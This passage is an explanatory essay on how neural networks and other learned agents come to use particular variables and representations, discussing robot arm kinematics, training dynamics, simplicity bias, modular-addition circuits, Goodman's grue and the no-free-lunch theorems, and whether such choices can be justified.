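# How learned agents choose their variables and representations, and whether the choice can be justified

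## What choosing variables means, and why the choice looks circular

Any description of a system starts from a choice of variables, the quantities that can vary in the description, such as position, colour or temperature. For most of the history of statistics, scientists made that choice by deciding what to measure before the analysis began. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) notes that most research on causality still begins from variables that somebody has supplied. Much of a study's prior knowledge is contained in the decision about what to measure. In machine learning, part of that decision happens during training. A neural network, a program with many numbers that training adjusts, takes in pixels or text and forms its own internal quantities to produce an answer. Other quantities would often have worked as well. This raises a question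 about mechanism, why a learner ends up with one set rather than another, and a question about justification, whether anything could show that the set was the right one.

### One arm, two descriptions

Take a robot arm that moves in a plane, with a fixed shoulder, an elbow, and two links of one metre each. One description lists its joint angles: θ₁ is the angle between the upper arm and the horizontal, and θ₂ is the angle by which the forearm turns away from the line of the upper arm. Another lists the position of the hand, x and y, in metres from the shoulder. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Planar Kinematics* gives the equations that lead from angles to hand for a three-link arm. Without the last link, and with both lengths equal to 1, they become:

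x = cos θ₁ + cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = sin θ₁ + sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

When θ₁ is 30° and θ₂ is 60°, the upper arm slopes up at 30°, the forearm points straight up, and the hand is at (0.87, 1.50). Each pair of angles gives exactly one hand position, but different pairs can give the same position. With θ₁ at 90° and θ₂ at −60°, the hand is at the same point, but the upper arm is vertical and the elbow is at (0, 1) instead of (0.87, 0.50). So the hand's position leaves out which way the elbow bends. With more joints, it leaves out more. A human arm has seven degrees of freedom without the fingers, and with the hand flat on a table the elbow can still swing through a continuous range of positions.

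For the two-joint arm, the descriptions carry nearly the same information, but they are not equally convenient. If there is a post at (0, 0.8), the upper arm hits it in the high-elbow posture and clears it in the low-elbow posture. One can work out whether the arm will hit the post from the joint angles, but not from the hand's position. *Redundancy-aware Action Spaces for Robot Learning* (2024) accordingly describes joint control as good for avoiding collisions, but notes that it tends to need more training data because the task usually concerns the hand.

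Hand coordinates are simpler, however, for pushing upward with a constant force f, because the instruction is a single constant. In joint coordinates, the low-elbow posture needs a torque of 0.87f at the shoulder and none at the elbow, while the high-elbow posture needs 0.87f at both, and these torques change as the arm moves. A policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) that outputs joint torques therefore has to learn the arm's geometry to push steadily. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Skills Using Compliant Movement Primitives* (2020) makes this argument for hand coordinates.

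Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of action variables matters in practice in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, using more than 13,000 real-robot trials. They trained over 500 policies to imitate expert demonstrations, some predicting joint angles and some predicting hand positions, either as absolute targets or as changes from the current state. Policies that predicted changes almost always did better than those that predicted absolute targets. The difference between joint angles and hand positions was less consistent. Among policies that predicted changes, a plain regression network averaged 79.7 with joint angles and 78.4 with hand positions, a gap smaller than the standard errors. With flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an action and so can represent several distinct good actions, the averages were 88.0 and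 82.9. Hand positions did relatively better, and sometimes came out ahead, when the researchers trained one policy across two different robots or started from a large pretrained robot model.

The elbow's two possible positions suggest why the learning method should matter. Suppose half the demonstrations reach (0.87, 1.50) with the elbow low and half with it high. A network that minimises squared error outputs the average of the demonstrations. The average of the hand positions is the target, but the average of the joint angles is θ₁ = 60° and θ₂ = 0°, a straight arm whose hand is at (1.00, 1.73), about 27 centimetres off. Feng and colleagues explain the success of flow matching with joint angles in a similar way, but their results only partly support this explanation. Switching to flow matching added 8.3 points for joints and 4.5 for the hand when policies predicted changes, but roughly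 8.5 points for each when they predicted absolute targets.

### Representations, latent variables, frames and biases

Suppose nobody supplies either description, and a network receives only camera images of the arm. Each image has thousands of pixels, but two angles account for everything that varies between images. The network's representation is the internal encoding of the images that it computes and uses. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) writes a representation as Z = h(X), where X stands for raw features such as pixels and h for any collection of (well-behaved) functions of them. This definition is very permissive, since it includes both the joint angles and the brightness of the image's top left corner.

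A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain the observations. If a model explains the images as generated by two hidden numbers, those numbers are latent variables. Nothing in the pixels identifies them as θ₁ and θ₂, because the pair θ₁ and θ₁ + θ₂ would generate the same images. The angle θ₂ gives the forearm's direction relative to the upper arm, and θ₁ + θ₂ gives its direction relative to the table.

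Philosophers require more of a representation than engineers do. An internal state that rises with the elbow angle may also rise with the length of the arm's shadow, so correlation alone does not determine which of the two the state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace this worry to Jerry Fodor and argue that the answer must come from the state's role in the system. The engineering sense is mostly enough for saying which variables a network has settled on, but the philosophical sense becomes hard to avoid once someone claims that the network represents the world correctly.

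A frame is the set of choices made before describing a system: its boundary, variables and coordinates. Designers of learning systems routinely choose frames. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) compares three for simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian can receive its neighbours' positions in global coordinates, in coordinates centred on itself, or in centred coordinates that also turn with the direction it faces.

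Every learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) recounts Leibniz's remark that some equation passes through any scatter of ink spots, but that people would call the equation a law only if it were simple. A preference for simplicity becomes definite only once the variables are chosen. When the hand slides along a straight edge, its path is a straight line in x and y but a curve in the joint angles. If the elbow is locked and the shoulder turns, the path is a straight line in the angles and an arc in x and y.

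### Where the choice happens, and whose choice it is

In a learned system, the choice of variables happens in three places. The designer picks the sensors and the architecture, which is the layout of the network's computation. A camera over the table and a set of encoders in the joints favour different variables. The training objective and the data determine which distinctions improve the network's training performance. In the example above, squared error penalised the split between elbow postures, and demonstrations that always kept the elbow low would have removed the split. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers step by step to reduce its error, arrives at one of the many solutions that fit. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen count the optimiser among the restrictions that make learning possible at all, along with explicit constraints and prior assumptions.

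An engineer who studies the finished arm also chooses variables, and this choice is separate from training. The engineer can describe the arm by joint angles, hand positions, power consumption or the activity of one unit in the network. The observer's variables, in which someone describes the agent, can easily differ from the agent's variables, which are the ones it computes and uses. For example, the engineer may be able to work out the elbow angle from the network's activity even though no later step in the network uses that angle. The network may also use a quantity that nobody has a name for.

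What counts as the arm's action depends on where the observer draws the agent's boundary. A policy network that outputs hand positions needs a solver to convert them into joint angles before the motors can move. The actions are hand positions if the boundary encloses only the network, and joint angles if it also encloses the solver. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a frame. In the paper, a frame includes a boundary, a reference such as a set of causal variables for deciding where an action originates, a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

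### The circularity argument

Why not simply test the candidates and keep the variables that do best? The trouble is that a test also needs variables. Put as an argument:

1. A preference for one set of variables over another needs evidence.
2. Evidence consists of records, and a record gives the values of some variables, which somebody or something picked out beforehand.
3. So the comparison already relies on a choice of variables.
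4. That earlier choice needs support as well, and steps 1 to 3 apply to it in turn.

Feng and colleagues, for instance, scored their policies on tasks such as touching a cube and moving a cup, which is to say on where the hand and the objects went. Someone who cared about wear on the motors would have kept different records. (Joint angles did well on the hand's own test, so presupposing a variable is at least not the same as rigging the result for it.)

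The problem is older than machine learning. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) describes it for quantities like mass. To test a theory of mass, physicists need a reliable way to measure mass, but to show that the method is reliable, they need a theory of how mass relates to force and motion.

Jørgensen and colleagues give a version of the problem precise enough to prove results about. Two quantities A and B have mean 0, variances 1 and 2, and covariance 1. Two causal models fit these data perfectly. In one, A causes B, and B equals A plus independent noise of variance 1. In the other, B causes A, and A equals half of B plus independent noise of variance ½. An intervention can distinguish them by setting a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. If B is held at 5, the mean of A stays at 0 in the first model and moves to 2.5 in the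 second.

One paper on causal models opens with a dialogue in which Sofia is sure that A causes B, and Omar does the experiment for her. He gets B to 5 and finds A stuck at 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too, and tells him to try again without disturbing A. When he finally reports B at 5 and A unchanged, she declares her model confirmed. But she only counted an action as "setting B" if it left A alone, which is what her model predicted would happen. The paper proves that if actions are interpreted this way, no experiment can refute any causal model that fits the passive observations. It then studies interpretations that avoid this circularity, each of which has some drawback. Sofia's objection still seems reasonable, because experimenters do botch interventions, and "you changed something else as well" is often the correct diagnosis.

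A chain of reasons like the one in steps 1 to 4 must stop at something that has no further support, return to its starting point, or go on forever. The traditional name for this is Agrippa's trilemma, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. For the arm, stopping might mean treating the raw camera readings as beyond question. Going in a circle would mean trusting the camera because it agrees with the joint encoders, and the encoders because they agree with the camera. An endless chain would mean checking the camera with a ruler, the ruler with a laser, and so on. Foundationalists accept a stopping point, coherentists accept mutual support, and infinitists accept an endless chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* presents these positions as responses to a single sceptical argument.

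### Redescription and rival predictions

Some choices of variables need no justification because the alternatives only redescribe the same facts, and no observation could favour one over another. Multiplying a Celsius reading by 9/5 and adding 32 gives the Fahrenheit reading, so every claim in one scale translates exactly into the other. Tal treats the choice between them as a matter of human consensus. The choice between degrees and radians for the arm's joints is similar.

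Other choices lead to different predictions. Someone who describes the arm only by its hand position, and assumes that equal hand positions have equal consequences, will be wrong if there is a post at (0, 0.8). Even descriptions that translate into each other perfectly can differ in which causal claims are true. In the textbook arm, the elbow motor sits at the end of the upper arm and turns the forearm relative to it. If the shoulder rises from 30° to 40°, θ₂ stays at 60°, but the forearm's direction relative to the table changes from 90° to 100°. So "the shoulder motor changes only the first variable" is true in joint angles and false in absolute directions. If the elbow motor is instead at the base, with a belt that keeps the forearm's direction steady, the claim is false in joint angles and true in absolute directions.

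The two kinds are not always easy to tell apart. The physicist Ernst Mach noted that thermometer fluids expand at different rates as they warm, so equal steps on one thermometer are unequal steps on another. He concluded that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until people adopt one as the standard. On that view, what looked like a discovery about temperature was partly a redescription. Tal sides with more recent work that finds scientists relied a good deal more on experiment, and less on convention, to settle such standards than Mach thought.

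Even an exact redescription can change what a learner predicts, because the learner's inductive bias works on the variables it has. The hand's coordinates, together with the direction the elbow bends, give the same information about the arm's posture as the two angles do. Yet the averaging network reached its target using one description and missed it by 27 centimetres using the other. Philosophers know the point from "grue", an artificial colour word that Nelson Goodman invented. A circular defence of one set of variables would be harmless if the alternatives only renamed the same claims, but it matters when the choice can change predictions.

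There are five main views about what could make a choice of variables right:

- Nothing could, since every learner has to accept some starting variables as given and can justify things only from there.
- The structure of the world could, because some variables follow divisions that exist whether or not anyone describes them.
- Interventions could, because the right variables are those that one can set from outside with definite effects on the others.
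- The agent's goals could, because good variables keep the distinctions that matter for what the agent is trying to achieve and drop the rest.
- Only an observer's frame could, so that a set of variables is right or wrong relative to that frame and never absolutely.

These views differ on four questions. Can data single out one set of variables, or will several always fit equally well? Do systems that train separately arrive at the same representation? Can a system succeed at a task with the wrong variables? And can variables and measurements that support each other give good reason to trust them, or does the circularity defeat the justification?

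## How training settles on one representation among many that fit

Gradient descent, the usual optimiser for neural networks, slightly adjusts the network's weights at each step in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training data. When two representations give the same loss, the loss favours neither, and which one the network learns depends on where the weights started and how they changed during training.

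The smallest network in which training settles on one of many representations that fit has one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit computes ax, and the output is b times that. If the right answer is always x, every pair of weights with ab = 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1). *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) showed that a² − b² stays constant throughout training if the steps are small. The starting weights therefore determine which of these pairs the network reaches. A network that starts at (0.1, 0.1) ends at (1, 1), and one that starts at (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49). The difference is harmless here because it only rescales the hidden quantity, but it can matter a good deal more in larger networks.

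### Strong correlations come first

Saxe and colleagues studied deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by weights and add. A single layer can compute anything such a network can, but the deep network learns in a different order.

Suppose a network with two hidden units has to learn the properties of a canary and a salmon. The animals share four properties (they move, grow, breathe and have skin), and each has one of its own: the canary flies and the salmon swims. A singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into independent patterns called modes, finds two modes in this table. What the animals have in common has strength 3, and what tells them apart has strength 1. If the network starts with small weights that keep the modes separate, the strength u that it has acquired for a mode after time t is

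u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

where s is the mode's strength in the data, u₀ is its tiny starting value in the network, and τ sets the time scale. With u₀ = 0.001 for both modes, the formula gives:

| Time (in units of τ) | Progress on what they share | Progress on what separates them | Prediction that a salmon flies (0 = no, 1 = yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 0.47 |
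| 3 | 100% | 29% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 0.02 |

At time 2 the network in effect has one variable, something like "animal", and it predicts flight about as strongly for the salmon as for the canary (0.52). The mistake later disappears without any new data. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) reports the same rise and fall in a slightly larger example and compares it with children who believe for a while that worms have bones.

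The network learns the modes in order because it has two layers. Along each mode, the update to each layer's weight is proportional to the size of the other layer's weight, so growth is slow while both are tiny and speeds up as they grow. A stronger correlation makes the updates larger from the start, so its mode reaches the fast phase sooner. In a single-layer network that starts from zero, both modes would be 86% complete at time 2, and the network would never predict that the salmon can fly.

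If training stops early, the network has learned the coarse variable but not the fine one. Much the same happens if the hidden layer is too small, because the network learns only the strongest modes that fit. A network with enough hidden units and training time learns both modes, but the loss does not determine how the hidden units encode them, because they can mix the two modes in any way that the output layer can undo.

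The size of a network's starting weights affects which representation it learns. Saxe and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks on the same data. When the weights started small, individual hidden units differed between the two networks, but the pattern of which items had similar hidden activity was nearly the same. When the weights started large, the networks still learned the same map from inputs to outputs, but the similarity patterns differed. In this model, a newly learned fact about one item extends to other items in proportion to the similarity of their hidden activity. So two networks that have learned the same map can differ in how strongly they extend a new fact about a pine to a rose.

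It is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary networks. In the 2013 paper, a nonlinear network followed the predicted curves fairly closely on one task, but Saxe and colleagues warned that the match probably depends on the problem.

### Simple features and arbitrary ones

Nonlinear networks can use features that a linear network cannot, but they do not always do so. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. One experiment stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit, and swapping the photographs at random hardly changed their outputs. The photographs were usable, since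 one of the four architectures scored 95.4% with the photographs alone.

Networks can ignore complex features even when those features are not redundant. Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features could give 100%. Fully connected networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. The reliance on the simple feature was hard to detect from training accuracy, because the networks still fitted between 98% and almost 100% of the training examples.

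The linear theory suggests one reason. Each complex feature put the two classes in alternating slabs along a line. If the slabs are symmetric about zero, the feature has no linear correlation with the class, even though it determines the class exactly. The simple feature has a strong linear correlation, so training starts to pick it up sooner. Whether a feature is simple depends on the variables supplied, as with the paths of the robot arm. For example, if one class is at 0 and the other is at −1 and 1, separating them takes two cuts on x but only one on |x|.

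Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, pointed out that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias relied on semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer, which are simpler than the networks people use in practice.

Simplicity bias pulls every training run in the same direction, but the runs still differ in other respects. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how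 long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. But in the standard model that the paper uses, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 4.5% with the second. The pair that gradient descent returns depends on the initial value of D.

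D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in full-sized networks. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

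A language model gave a similar result. Across 100 versions that scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on judging whether sentences mean the same thing, the correlation between the model's gender associations for professions and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The architecture therefore did not force the model to rely on gender. These experiments measured behaviour, so they show that the versions learned different things, but not which internal variables were responsible.

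### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition wraps round, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points around a circle, as an earlier study had found, but Zhong and colleagues argued that they used the circle in two different ways.

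The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates of the two points. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the points. On a twelve-hour face, 11 + 3 and 5 + 9 both give 2. The midpoint of 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1, and the midpoint of 5 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 7. So an answer of 2 corresponds to the line through 1 and 7, which the network can find using absolute values, without multiplication. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Networks compensate by combining several circles with the numbers in different orders. In the example that Zhong and colleagues analysed, one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

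What decided between the algorithms was a design detail. Attention is the part of a transformer that weights the inputs according to their content, and it can supply the multiplication that the clock needs. Zhong and colleagues varied its strength from none to full. Low settings gave pizzas and high settings gave clocks, with a sharp transition that moved as the networks got wider. All these networks had perfect validation accuracy. (Only 34% of the perfect one-layer networks had clearly circular encodings in the first place. The rest used lines and other curves that the paper left mostly unexplained.)

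Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the split between clocks and pizzas. They studied whole groups of neurons together, including those in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the same disc. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. They did find a difference due to design, since a network that adds the two input encodings together produces the disc, while one that places them side by side produces a torus, the surface of a doughnut. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and finds that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder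 Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

The original two networks did differ measurably. The pizza network's confidence in the right answer depended heavily on the distance between the two numbers, while the clock network's depended on it much less. Whether that makes two representations or one seems to depend partly on the level of description, and the papers have not agreed on that. The evidence for the circle itself is stronger. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity across studies of the task, though the 34% figure suggests it is less universal than that description implies.

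### Grid cells and the choice of target

Grid cells are neurons in mammals' brains that each fire at many places in an environment, arranged in a triangular lattice. Banino and colleagues (2018) trained a network to track its position from its own movements, and some of its units developed similar firing patterns. They had not built these patterns in by hand, but that alone does not show that every good navigator would develop them.

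In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained thousands of networks to track position and traced the grid-like units to the training target. The networks had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds around one location, and the grid-like patterns depended on how the designers had shaped those responses. With other targets, networks could learn to track position without forming these patterns.

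The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) cites later papers in the argument over when grid cells appear in trained networks, including one whose title attributes navigation in virtual agents to cells other than grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others reported in 2023 that a self-supervised objective, which needs no supplied answers, can generate grid cells, so they aren't merely an artefact of one training target. But if the designers' choice of output encoding helped produce a familiar variable inside a network, its presence is weak evidence that the task requires it.

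### The same picture from different insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compares networks with nearly identical outputs. Some came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred images by choosing which ones to keep. A small network generates each image by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks to produce the same images.

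In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing one weight smoothly opens the mouth. In the gradient-trained version, changing a weight typically distorts the picture in no particular way. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a similar contrast for a butterfly. The gradient-trained copy drew almost the same butterfly, but its internal activity was asymmetric and did not follow the butterfly's visible parts. Kumar and colleagues call such a representation fractured, because it encodes one regularity in several separate pieces, and entangled, because it ties together things that should vary independently. They call the Picbreeder kind unified and factored.

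Gradient descent may not be the only cause of fractured representations. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions, though only within a narrow range of depths and patterns of connection. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models, which process both images and text, in place of the human breeders. The one skull network it examined was less fractured than a gradient-trained one, but no single weight neatly controlled the opening of the mouth. Both the search method and the architecture seem to matter, but the evidence on each is still limited.

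The difference can affect behaviour. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks on part of their input range, first towards a variation and then back, and checked how well the networks preserved their behaviour on the rest. Unified networks forgot substantially less. However, Lehman and Stanley had helped to propose the original hypothesis, and they took their unified networks from Picbreeder or built them by hand. They also expect the advantage only when the new training suits the network's existing structure.

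A small example shows why that condition matters. Let r(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. One network computes k·(r(x) + r(−x)), and another computes k₁·r(x) + k₂·r(−x). With k, k₁ and k₂ all equal to 1, both give exactly |x|. Now suppose only these three weights are retrained, on new data in which x is always positive and the slope has doubled. In the first network, k goes to 2, which steepens both halves of the curve. In the second, only the right half changes. Sharing the weight therefore gives the right values for negative x if the thing being modelled is still symmetric, but the wrong ones if only its right half changed.

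Lehman and Stanley point out that, between −1 and 1, the function |x| matches a repeating triangle wave, which is just as unified but continues differently outside that range. They acknowledge that the best choice may depend on the experimenter's intent, or that there may be no single best choice.

### Explaining a selection and justifying it

We can explain why a network has certain variables by citing causes, such as its starting weights, the strength of a correlation or the form of its target. To justify those variables, we need a reason to expect them to serve well. In the case of Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, simplicity bias explains why the networks relied on the 95% feature but doesn't justify it, because that was the wrong feature to rely on.

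Explaining why training produced certain variables can still help us judge whether they are justified. When the starting value of D determines an epidemic forecast, we have good reason to distrust the forecast, because the programmer could have changed it by typing a different number, without anything about the disease being different. The variables in the canary and salmon network depend on correlations in the data, so different animals would have produced different variables. This is a better basis for the variables, but it supports them only if the strongest correlations in the training data are also the ones that will last, which we can't establish from the equations of learning.

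Training dynamics show how learning gets past one circle, although they can't break the similar circle of justification. To know which animals are birds, a learner needs to know which features matter for being a bird, but to know which features matter, it needs to know which animals are birds. Saxe and colleagues (2018) showed that a deep linear network starting from small random weights learns both together, provided the category stands out enough from the noise. In a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a group of 40 items that tend to share 40 features can be enough. The network needs no justified starting point, but it does need a table of items and features, and someone had to choose which 1,600 features to record. With a different list, the same equations could have led to different categories.

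## The view that the choice must be accepted as given

The first of the five views is that every learner, like the network with its 1,600 features, has to accept some variables before anything can count as evidence, so evidence cannot justify those variables.

The arguments for this view come from philosophy, logic and computer science, but most of them use the same device, which is to swap the values of a two-valued variable in some of the cases and ask what makes the original variable better than the swapped one.

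### Green and grue

Suppose every emerald anyone has examined so far is green. Nelson Goodman's word "grue" applies to a thing if someone examines it before some future date, say the start of 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. An emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue.

| Emerald | First examined | Green or blue | Grue or bleen |
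|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | green | grue |
| 2 | 2024 | green | grue |
| 3 | 2026 | green | grue |
| 4, if all emeralds are green | 2031 | green | bleen |
| 4, if all emeralds are grue | 2031 | blue | grue |

The first three emeralds fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses disagree about the fourth.

The obvious complaint is that "grue" has a date hidden in it. Whether that is so depends on the words one starts with. Write 0 for green and 1 for blue, and 0 for "examined before 2030" and 1 for "not examined before 2030". The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. With 0 for grue and 1 for bleen,

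grue-or-bleen = colour XOR date

colour = grue-or-bleen XOR date

People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date. Rudolf Carnap suggested that induction should use only predicates whose definitions mention no particular place or time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that this fails because the two languages are symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or meaning marks one pair of words as the dated pair.

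Richard Swinburne pointed to a different asymmetry. One can tell that an emerald is green without knowing the date, but not that it is grue. This is true of people and ordinary cameras, but an instrument with a built-in clock could light up for grue things, and its user would need the date to work out which of them were green. The objection that the clock makes this instrument odder is a claim about how the world works and needs its own defence.

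Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", because people have projected far more hypotheses containing "green", or other words for the same things, than hypotheses containing "grue". When two hypotheses conflict and have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. If neither is better entrenched, neither is fit for projection. Goodman thought no one could ask for more justification than this. In his view, even the rules of logic are justified by a mutual adjustment between the rules and the particular inferences that people accept.

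Entrenchment describes fairly well how people choose their predicates, but as a justification it has an awkward consequence. A community that had always said "grue" would be just as right to expect blue emeralds from 2030 onwards. Goodman more or less accepted this, since he thought projectibility depends on the language that people have used. Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, argued that the theory is inadequate as a solution. It also gives little help with a newly initialised neural network, which has never projected anything. (The construction isn't limited to colours, and one can build grue-like causal variables in the same way.)

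### Why similarity needs weights

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that counting shared properties cannot show that one pair of different things is more alike than another. This result is called the ugly duckling theorem. It means that such a count cannot show that green things are more alike than grue things, even though a green emerald and a blue one can both be grue.

Suppose there are n possible kinds of object, and a predicate is any division of them into those it applies to and those it doesn't. There are then 2ⁿ predicates. A predicate shared by two different kinds A and B must apply to both, but it may or may not apply to each of the other n − 2 kinds, so A and B share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. This number is the same for every pair of kinds, so a duckling shares as many predicates with a swan as one swan shares with another swan of a slightly different kind.

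For example, suppose birds are either white or grey, and either long-necked or short-necked. There are then four kinds of bird and 16 predicates, and any two kinds share four of them. A white long-necked bird and a white short-necked bird share "white", "white or long-necked", "white or short-necked", and the predicate that applies to every bird. A white long-necked bird and a grey short-necked bird also share four. One of these is "white and long-necked, or grey and short-necked", which we can shorten to "matched".

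Whether a feature is a compound depends on which features we start with. Most people would say that "white" should count for more than "matched" because "matched" is a compound, meaning "white and long-necked, or grey and short-necked". But if we start with "white" and "matched", then "long-necked" is the compound, meaning "white and matched, or grey and unmatched". The starting features also affect how similar two birds are, if we count only agreement on those features. With colour and neck length, a white long-necked bird agrees with a grey long-necked one on one feature and with a grey short-necked one on none. With colour and matching, these numbers are reversed.

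The theorem gives every predicate the same weight, but a learner doesn't have to. If it gives some predicates more weight, it can find some things more alike than others. The theorem rules out deriving these weights from counting predicates, but it leaves open whether some weightings are better than others, and why.

### One unseen input

The no-free-lunch theorems apply a similar counting argument to prediction. A learner has to give each string of three bits a label, 0 or 1. It has seen seven of the eight strings:

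| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| 000, 001, 010, 100 | 0 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 1 |
| 111 | not seen |

The rules "label 1 if at least two bits are 1" and "label 1 if exactly two bits are 1" both fit the seven labels, but the first predicts 1 for the last input and the second predicts 0.

There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label all eight strings. These labelings form 128 pairs, and the two in each pair agree on the seven strings the learner has seen but differ on 111. Both give the learner the same data, so it makes the same prediction for both and is right about exactly one. Every learner is therefore right for 128 of the 256 labelings, including one that always answers 0 and one that finds the simplest rule and predicts the opposite.

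Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use the example of a bowl of oatmeal with three yes-or-no features, where two of the eight possible combinations are unseen. Those two combinations can be labelled in four ways. Every learner gets both labels right in one of these cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last.

David Wolpert proved the general result in the 1990s. Averaged uniformly over all possible learning situations, every algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training data. With two labels, that error is ½. Wolpert concluded that cross-validation, which picks the model that does best on data held back from training, has no more justification in advance than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the model that does worst. His claim was about what anyone can prove without assumptions about the thing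 to be learned. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, he did not claim that algorithms do equally well in practice.

The argument also bears on the choice of variables, because changing the label can turn one of the two rules above into the other. If a new label equals the old one except on 111, where it has the opposite value, then "exactly two ones" in the old label becomes "at least two ones" in the new label. The new label is to the old one as grue is to green. A learner that prefers threshold rules will make opposite predictions about 111 depending on which label it receives, and Wolpert's average gives no reason to supply one label rather than the other.

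The weak point is the uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who observed that a uniform distribution over labellings describes a random universe in which learning is impossible. In the example, the seven known labels give no information about the eighth, because the uniform distribution makes both completions equally probable. All learners therefore do equally well on average.

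Wolpert answered that non-uniform distributions are as likely to favour one algorithm as its rival, and that anyone who relies on an algorithm must show that the true distribution suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he still assumes a uniform distribution, now over the distributions themselves. They think he must justify that assumption, and also the assumption that learning situations have a probability distribution at all.

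That reply seems right, but a weaker result needs no such distribution. For every algorithm that draws a conclusion from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. So every such algorithm needs an inductive bias, which is enough to support the view that a learner must start with something it has not learned from the data.

### Simple data and simple networks

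Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real datasets are much simpler than uniformly random ones and that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. They measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that outputs the data. At most about one string in a thousand has a program that is 11 or more bits shorter than the string itself.

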